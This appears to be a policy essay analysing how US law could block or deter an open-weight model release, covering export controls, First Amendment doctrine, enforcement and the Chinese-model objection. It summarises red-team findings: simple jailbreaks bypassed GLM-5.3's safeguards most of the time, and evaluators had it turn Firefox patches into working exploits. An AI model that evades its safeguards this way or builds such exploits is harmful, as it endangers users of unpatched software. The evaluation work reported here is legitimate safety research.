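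Timing would be a bigger problem. Officials acted on a weakness that Amazon reportedly found in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, the letter would have arrived days too late. The June 26 compromise also depended on Anthropic controlling who could log in. To stop Heron, Commerce would have to send its letter before Friday and base it on tests of the model, because it would have no incidents to cite yet.

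Millrace gave officials a chance to intervene before release by announcing its plans, which no federal law required it to do. Export threats work best against developers who are already cooperating, and if Commerce regularly sent letters making such threats, the next company might publish without warning.

A letter worded like the one Anthropic received would also deny Millrace's foreign engineers access to Heron, including some who might be able to make it safer. Rozenshtein raised this objection in June, and Commerce addressed it two weeks later by exempting Anthropic's staff. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually replace letters to individual companies with a temporary export category, 0Y521, that specifies the technical features of concern. That category, combined with a new exception to section 734.7, would amount to a capability ceiling on open weights without an act of Congress.

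Legal scholars disagree about how such a rule would fare in court. Cremean (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, expects judges to uphold agency decisions on exports, and the 2018 act exempts those decisions from most ordinary court review. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the government only "a narrow path" to regulating open weights. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after *Loper Bright* in 2024. Millrace would therefore do better to argue that the act does not authorize the order than that officials misjudged the danger.

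Export law can do much less once a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help then, but "only at the right chokepoints". The weights are an unpromising chokepoint because current regulations stop applying to them on publication. The advanced chips needed to run a large model remain subject to control, but restricting them affects every model that runs on them, including harmless ones. Just Security objects that controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States and would end open access by forcing developers to check each user's identity.

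### Emergency powers and government contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury uses it for sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. The act is poorly suited to stopping Heron's release. Millrace is an American company giving away its own file, so officials would first have to identify a foreign interest in the property.

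The act also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, which forbids the president to use these powers to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, in any format. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A finished set of weights is arguably informational material too, and the company that sued over Fable made that argument about a hosted model. The exemption does not protect some items that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism, so officials might argue that a model with biological capabilities is one of those items.

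Congress wrote the Berman Amendment into the statute, but section 734.7 is a regulation that Commerce can rewrite. An administration determined to stop Heron would therefore use export controls rather than emergency powers.

Agencies could apply weaker pressure by refusing to buy from any developer that publishes weights above the ceiling. A company with large defense contracts would take that seriously, but Millrace might have no such contracts. Restricting what a contractor publishes outside its government work, as a condition of its contracts, could also face a First Amendment challenge.

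So far the administration has used procurement to oppose restrictions. Chatham House describes a June 5 directive telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Earlier in 2026, the Department of War labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be given that label, and the two are fighting over it in court. The June 5 directive poses little problem for a developer of open weights, because an agency can run a downloaded model however it likes.

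### Whether weights are speech

A new statute could give officials clear authority over domestic releases, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a license. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled 2–1 in his favor. The majority held that source code is expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publication. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling has no binding force.

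Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but required a license for the same code in electronic form. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what a program does when someone runs it, and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid. The Sixth Circuit's decisions bind federal judges in Ohio, where Millrace is based.

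Both cases concerned code that a person had written and others could read. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can learn what Millrace's engineers think by reading a trillion of them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues on this basis that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

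Opponents focus on what models produce. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. An essay in Lawfare goes further and says language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would subject restrictions to the strictest review. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot can express opinions that neither its maker nor its user holds, so its output is hard to see as communication between people. It concedes that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

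The view that weights are mostly functional seems stronger, at least for someone who downloads Heron to run it. It is less convincing for researchers, who learn about models by examining their weights and publish modified versions to demonstrate their findings. A court that followed *Junger* might therefore give weights some protection but allow a restriction that served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened no more expression than necessary. A narrow ceiling would have a reasonable chance of passing that test, much better than a ban on all open weights would have.

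The wording of the ceiling could also matter. A cyber threshold based on whether a model can break into a network concerns what the software does, while a biological threshold based on how well a model explains laboratory methods looks more like a rule about information. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups as a restriction on the content of speech, but upheld the ban. A biological ceiling might need an equally strong justification, and preventing a pandemic could be one.

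### Licensing a release in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or stopping speech before anyone has heard it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

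The hydrogen bomb case suggests that a judge might temporarily block Heron's release if the danger were grave enough. But the government could rely on a statute on nuclear secrets in that case, and no comparable law covers AI models.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that Congress should build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because if Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights were speech, the government could lose its power to stop releases just when it needed it.

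The Supreme Court set out the standard protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to forbid a film, it must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules failed these requirements, because an application could wait indefinitely once officials referred it to the president, and the applicant had no meaningful way to challenge a refusal in court. The directive to Anthropic would have failed them too, since it set no deadline or standard for granting a license.

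A law designed to meet these requirements might make Millrace notify the government 30 days before publication and supply the weights for testing. Officials would then have to clear Heron or ask a judge to block it, and the judge would have perhaps another 30 days to rule. A longer wait would give testers more time but would be harder to defend.

The hardest part is the burden of proof. Safety is a reason to put it on the developer, but *Freedman* puts it on the government, and officials with only a small trial would often fail to meet it. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring every covered developer to complete a sufficiently large trial before release. The government would then only have to prove that the result exceeded the published threshold. A court might also find that a ceiling is unrelated to the content of speech, in which case the full *Freedman* procedure might not apply,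 but the law would still need clear standards and a way to appeal.

### Developers, model hosts and cloud providers

The government could enforce a ceiling against the developer, the websites that host the weights, or the cloud companies that rent out the computers that run them.

| Point of enforcement | Possible order | Who loses access | Remaining gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Keep the weights private | Everyone outside the company | Theft and leaks |
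| Model hosts such as Hugging Face | Remove the file and known copies | People who rely on major download sites | File-sharing networks, foreign sites, altered copies |
| Cloud providers | Refuse to run the model | Users without their own hardware | Private computers, foreign clouds, disguised copies |

An order to the developer is by far the most effective way to stop a release, because before release only the developer has the model weights. It also raises the greatest prior restraint problem.

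Hosts can quickly find and remove exact copies of a model, because software can check each file's digital fingerprint. But fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the fingerprint, so hosts would have to find altered versions by other means. Officials would also need legal authority to order a removal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. If model weights count as speech, threatening Hugging Face to get a model removed could be unlawful.

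Cloud enforcement matters most for large models. Heron has at least a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes and require about four high-end chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, though a criminal group or a well-funded laboratory could buy them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that companies providing access are often best placed to deal with abuse. But cloud companies do not normally inspect what their customers run and may not recognize Heron on a rented machine. The Biden administration proposed making cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but the rule never took effect.

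MacCarthy thinks enforcement against American hosts and cloud providers would make a ban worthwhile. He compares it to bans on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people evade them. A ban would push a dangerous model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as stolen credit cards. He sees the real gap in foreign companies and servers beyond the reach of American law.

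MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." The people a ceiling is meant to stop are the most willing to use an obscure site or an illegal copy, and the hospitals and startups that would obey the law were unlikely to attack anyone.

Both arguments are partly right, but banning a model that is already public is more useful against cyberattacks than against biological threats. Many cybercriminals want easy, reliable tools, so removing Heron from major sites and cloud services could reduce the number of attacks. Fewer programmers would also work on improving it, though a foreign intelligence service would hardly be affected. In biology, one determined group with one copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so reducing the number of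 casual users would achieve much less.

### Penalties after publication

Punishing a company after publication is usually easier to defend in court than blocking publication, because a judge can examine what happened. This is a good compromise for most speech. A newspaper that prints a libel can publish a correction and pay damages, but a fine on Millrace would leave every copy of Heron in use.

Fines can still influence the decision to publish, but existing export penalties were not designed for free downloads. Under the 2018 act, the maximum civil fine per violation is about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The first figure would apply to a free file, though the government might count each foreign download as a separate violation. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, which would probably worry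 Millrace's executives more than any fine.

Larger fines would deter large companies better, but a small developer can lose no more than it owns. If someone used Heron to cause $10 billion in damage and Millrace had $500 million in assets, even a penalty that bankrupted the company would cover only a twentieth of the loss. Deterrence also fails when a developer wrongly believes that its model is safe. If Millrace had to wait for an independent test before release, the test would catch that mistake while the company still had the only copy of the model.

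## Arguments over an American ceiling while Chinese weights are free to download

Even if the government could lawfully stop Millrace from publishing Heron, a would-be attacker could download a Chinese model instead. NTIA raised this problem in 2024, when it noted that if other capable countries did not restrict weights too, the risks would "persist regardless of U.S. policy". The objection to an American ceiling combines three claims:

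- Chinese weights as capable as the blocked American model are already public or soon will be.
- Attackers will use them.
- Ordinary users who cannot get the best American open models will adopt Chinese ones.

If all three are true, a ceiling costs American companies customers and influence and prevents very few attacks.

### How far Chinese open models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed comparison models and $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) separately found that GLM-5.2 had roughly the cyber skills of a closed model released four months earlier.

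Kimi K3 then became the best-known Chinese open model. Moonshot AI announced it on July 16 and published the weights 11 days later (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed it and found it well behind the closed frontier. In one test, models had to turn known browser flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, while the best American models succeeded in 20 on average. On the simulated company network, those models reached step 28.5 of 32, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

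Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos had about five months earlier.

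Epoch AI measures a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If we count back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos appeared. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the kind of work Mythos did but does it less reliably. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but still short of the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

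Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This network has stronger security than the earlier one and, unlike it, no deliberately planted route in. If open models remain six or seven months behind closed ones, an open model could do the same in the first half of 2027.

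The claim that Chinese equivalents will soon be public is well supported for cyberattack capabilities, if "soon" means about half a year. AISI warns against applying its estimate to other capabilities, and nobody appears to have measured the lag in biology as carefully.

### Whether attackers would use Chinese models

GLM-5.3's safeguards would not be hard for attackers to bypass. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers had a similar experience when they imitated an unsophisticated hacker and met no refusals (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

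The Epoch team had GLM-5.3 exploit the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model studied fixes that Mozilla published for its Firefox browser, identified the flaws they repaired, and built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, after initial spending that brought the total above $100,000.

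Withholding Heron would do little to stop someone who wanted to attack Firefox this way. But similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, even though the team spent about $100,000 on them too. A stronger open model might succeed, and a ceiling could keep that added capability from attackers.

Many criminals may not even need GLM-5.3. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks, but sees little evidence that they routinely use it to discover new flaws. Old, unpatched flaws still work well enough. The objection is convincing for this kind of crime, because attackers' existing tools are enough, but less convincing for a group whose targets have patched the old flaws.

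Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, went further in the fall, concluding that even an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have accelerated existing risks without creating a new class of them. He had seen little public evidence of serious new harm more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. After "Black October", a subsequent run of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it".

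Defenders had been working with Mythos for more than four months by the time the GLM-5.3 weights came out. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for trusted defenders, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A quiet September might therefore show either that an open-weight Mythos would have been harmless in April or that the defenders' head start prevented harm.

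### When a ceiling would buy time

If Heron is weaker than the best public model, blocking it keeps almost nothing from attackers. Most American open models today seem to be in that position. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, scored below a Chinese model on three of the four biology tests in the company's own comparison.

The objection fails if Heron would be the first open model with a dangerous capability, because no Chinese substitute exists yet. Publishing Heron would make that capability openly available, and Chinese developers could build on it. This could happen if a leading American lab published a recent closed model. The Manhattan Institute's antitrust trade might encourage such a release once the model passed its evaluations.

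The value of a ceiling depends on how long a comparable Chinese model takes to arrive and what defenders do in the meantime. The published lag overstates that time because it measures how far open models trail the closed frontier, and American open models usually trail it too.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a closed model gains a new hacking skill in January, and a Chinese open model matches it six months later, in July. In January, 1,000 company networks have flaws that this skill can exploit. Defenders with access to the closed model fix 20% of the remaining vulnerable networks each month. Once any open model has the skill, attackers can use it, but so can more defenders, which raises the monthly repair rate to 30%. Each network still vulnerable at the start of a month in which attackers have the skill counts as one network-month of exposure.

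| When Heron is ready | Networks still exposed | Exposure if Millrace publishes at once | Exposure if Heron waits until July | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, level with the closed frontier | 1,000 | 3,333 | 874 | 2,459 |
| May, four months behind | 410 | 1,365 | 874 | 491 |
| July, six months behind | 262 | 874 | 874 | 0 |

Holding Heron back in January avoids almost three-quarters of the exposure. Doing so in May still avoids about a third, although the Chinese equivalent is only two months away. By July, when that equivalent is out, a ceiling avoids none of it.

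These results include the help open models give defenders, since patching speeds up when one appears. But they depend on someone patching during the wait. If nobody fixed anything before July, all 1,000 networks would still be exposed, and total exposure would be 3,333 network-months whether Millrace published in January or July. Finding flaws is also not enough, as the Firefox tests showed. A fix that has not reached users can even help attackers by pointing them to the flaw.

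A ceiling on biological capabilities would have to hold for years to be of much use, and a Chinese release could make it ineffective at any time. The case for foreign cooperation is therefore strongest for these capabilities, because an American ceiling on them would achieve the least on its own.

### What American developers would lose

Sharma compares China's approach to how Huawei spread its telecommunications equipment. Chinese companies give the weights away and sell services around them, and countries that build on those weights come to depend on the supplier. American researchers also use Chinese models heavily. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research".

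A ceiling would reduce adoption of American open models most at the levels where it prevents the least harm. If it blocked Heron when Chinese developers already offered something better, programmers who wanted a strong open model would have to choose a Chinese one, and the public would be no safer. If Heron would have been the best open model in the world, programmers would have no equal Chinese model to switch to until a Chinese substitute arrived.

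A relative ceiling would rise with the best public model, as the floating threshold in the 2025 export rule was designed to do, and so avoid the worst combination. But it would also in effect let Moonshot or Z.ai decide how dangerous a model an American company could publish.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Some Chinese developers have started to limit what they release, though the objection usually assumes that China will keep releasing its strongest models. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

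K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. It kept its general coding skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2 percent. That is modestly encouraging for anyone who fears that a cyber ceiling would block every good coding model. But K3.1 Pro still hacked better than Kimi K3, so the measures slowed Moonshot's progress in hacking without reversing it.

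The pledge is also looser than it sounds. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, an open model that trails them by six months satisfies the pledge automatically. If the term means the best open model, then what American companies publish affects what Moonshot will publish. An open Heron with stronger hacking skills would raise that frontier, and Moonshot could then release a similarly capable model without breaking its pledge.

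The Chinese government could also cut off the supply of Chinese weights. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. The draft was open for public comment, and AsiaOne's account does not make clear whether it would cover the weights of a general-purpose model. Lawfare has noted reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. An analysis in Tech Policy Press concludes that China's leaders want both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them. If Beijing did restrict its strongest models, an American ceiling would prevent far more harm, and American developers would face less foreign competition.

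### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3 set off a public argument among American companies within days of its announcement. On July 24, while officials were considering action against Chinese open models, Nvidia published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios. Anthropic did not sign, and Dario Amodei replied on July 27, the day Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights.

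Nvidia and the other signers argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can. They also said that outsiders cannot see when a closed model fails, and that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

The July attack on Hugging Face gives the defensive argument some support. Hugging Face used an open model on its own servers to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done. This took hours instead of days and kept its sensitive data in-house. The Atlantic Council points out that the model was Chinese. But anyone could already download that model, so the case is better evidence for the value of open models in general than for the need to publish one above a ceiling. Defenders can use any public weights that attackers use,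 so they need a stronger model mainly against attackers who have stolen a closed model or built their own.

In a reply that Anthropic published, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where defense would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. In his view, mandatory testing of both open and closed models would settle such questions, with exemptions for less capable models such as those from startups and universities.

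Neither side had decisive evidence. The biological argument concerns what future models might do, and the Active Site trial found that mid-2025 models did not help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. Given this uncertainty, mandatory testing is better than waiting until harms are demonstrated, the approach favored in the letter. Waiting is reasonable for ordinary software, which a company can patch, but it is a poor rule when the harm could be a pandemic and nobody can withdraw the weights.

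Both sides stood to gain from their positions. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and signers such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers. Many of the smaller signers build products on models they did not have to train. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this was his aim. David Sacks accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei's other proposals, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. OpenAI is harder to place because it sells closed models but has also published open ones and signed the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described its chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to be on both sides.

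### Responses to foreign weights

Some officials favored banning Chinese open models. According to CEPA, a think tank, the case for a ban rests on claims that the models use stolen American technology and endanger national security. Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's models and on export-controlled Nvidia chips. Those allegations might justify sanctions, but as Amodei observed, a ban on use by American businesses would not affect attackers. A ban would also be hard to draft. The Atlantic Council asks how it would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a version improved by an American startup and later hosted in Europe.

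*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* proposes a more gradual approach, in which most measures would wait for a government finding of unacceptable risk. Its author thinks the same measures could apply to cyberattacks and other misuse, and hopes that better safeguards will make them unnecessary. Tying the measures to test results would spare harmless Chinese models. But a finding made after Moonshot has published a model would come too late to keep it from attackers, so the tests would have to come earlier.

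That is possible without China's formal agreement. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the weights came out. They could not delay the release, but they could warn defenders about what was coming. An American ceiling might make such tests more useful by supplying a standard to measure models against. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Washington had no detailed safety standards for either at the time.

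Stopping a Chinese release would take Beijing's cooperation. Amodei wrote that testing has to be global to be effective and thought China might agree to limited measures against AI-assisted biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. China also has a domestic reason to cooperate. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out that China has the world's most sophisticated internet censorship, yet has let its companies distribute models that permanently escape it. The two governments could start with a shared biological test and a promise to delay the release of any model that failed. Verifying that promise would be difficult, since each side would have to trust the other's test results or let foreign testers examine unreleased weights.

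On the day President Trump received President Xi at the White House in September, Hedlin argued that the United States should develop safer open models of its own, because abandoning the field would leave the rest of the world to rely on Chinese ones. Strong American open models would also make the two governments' commitments comparable in any agreement, whereas China could otherwise dismiss an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. Hedlin also wants the United States to share its safety methods, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

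To pay for this, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set standards for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no ownership stake. Agencies that benefit from running models themselves would give preference to secure American open models. The leading closed labs would consider selling distillation rights, so American open-weight developers could legally train on the outputs of the best models.

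This plan's payment criteria could include a ceiling. Millrace would collect the money only if testers could not fine-tune Heron past the biological line, which would give the company a reason to remove the dangerous ability instead of just training the model to refuse. A company that did not want the money could still publish any model.

Safer American models would mostly change what hospitals, startups and foreign governments use. An attacker would still choose the most dangerous model available from any country. Hedlin's plan would reduce the risk from attackers only if Chinese developers adopted the American safety methods. They would be more likely to do so if the methods were free and did not make their models worse at ordinary work.
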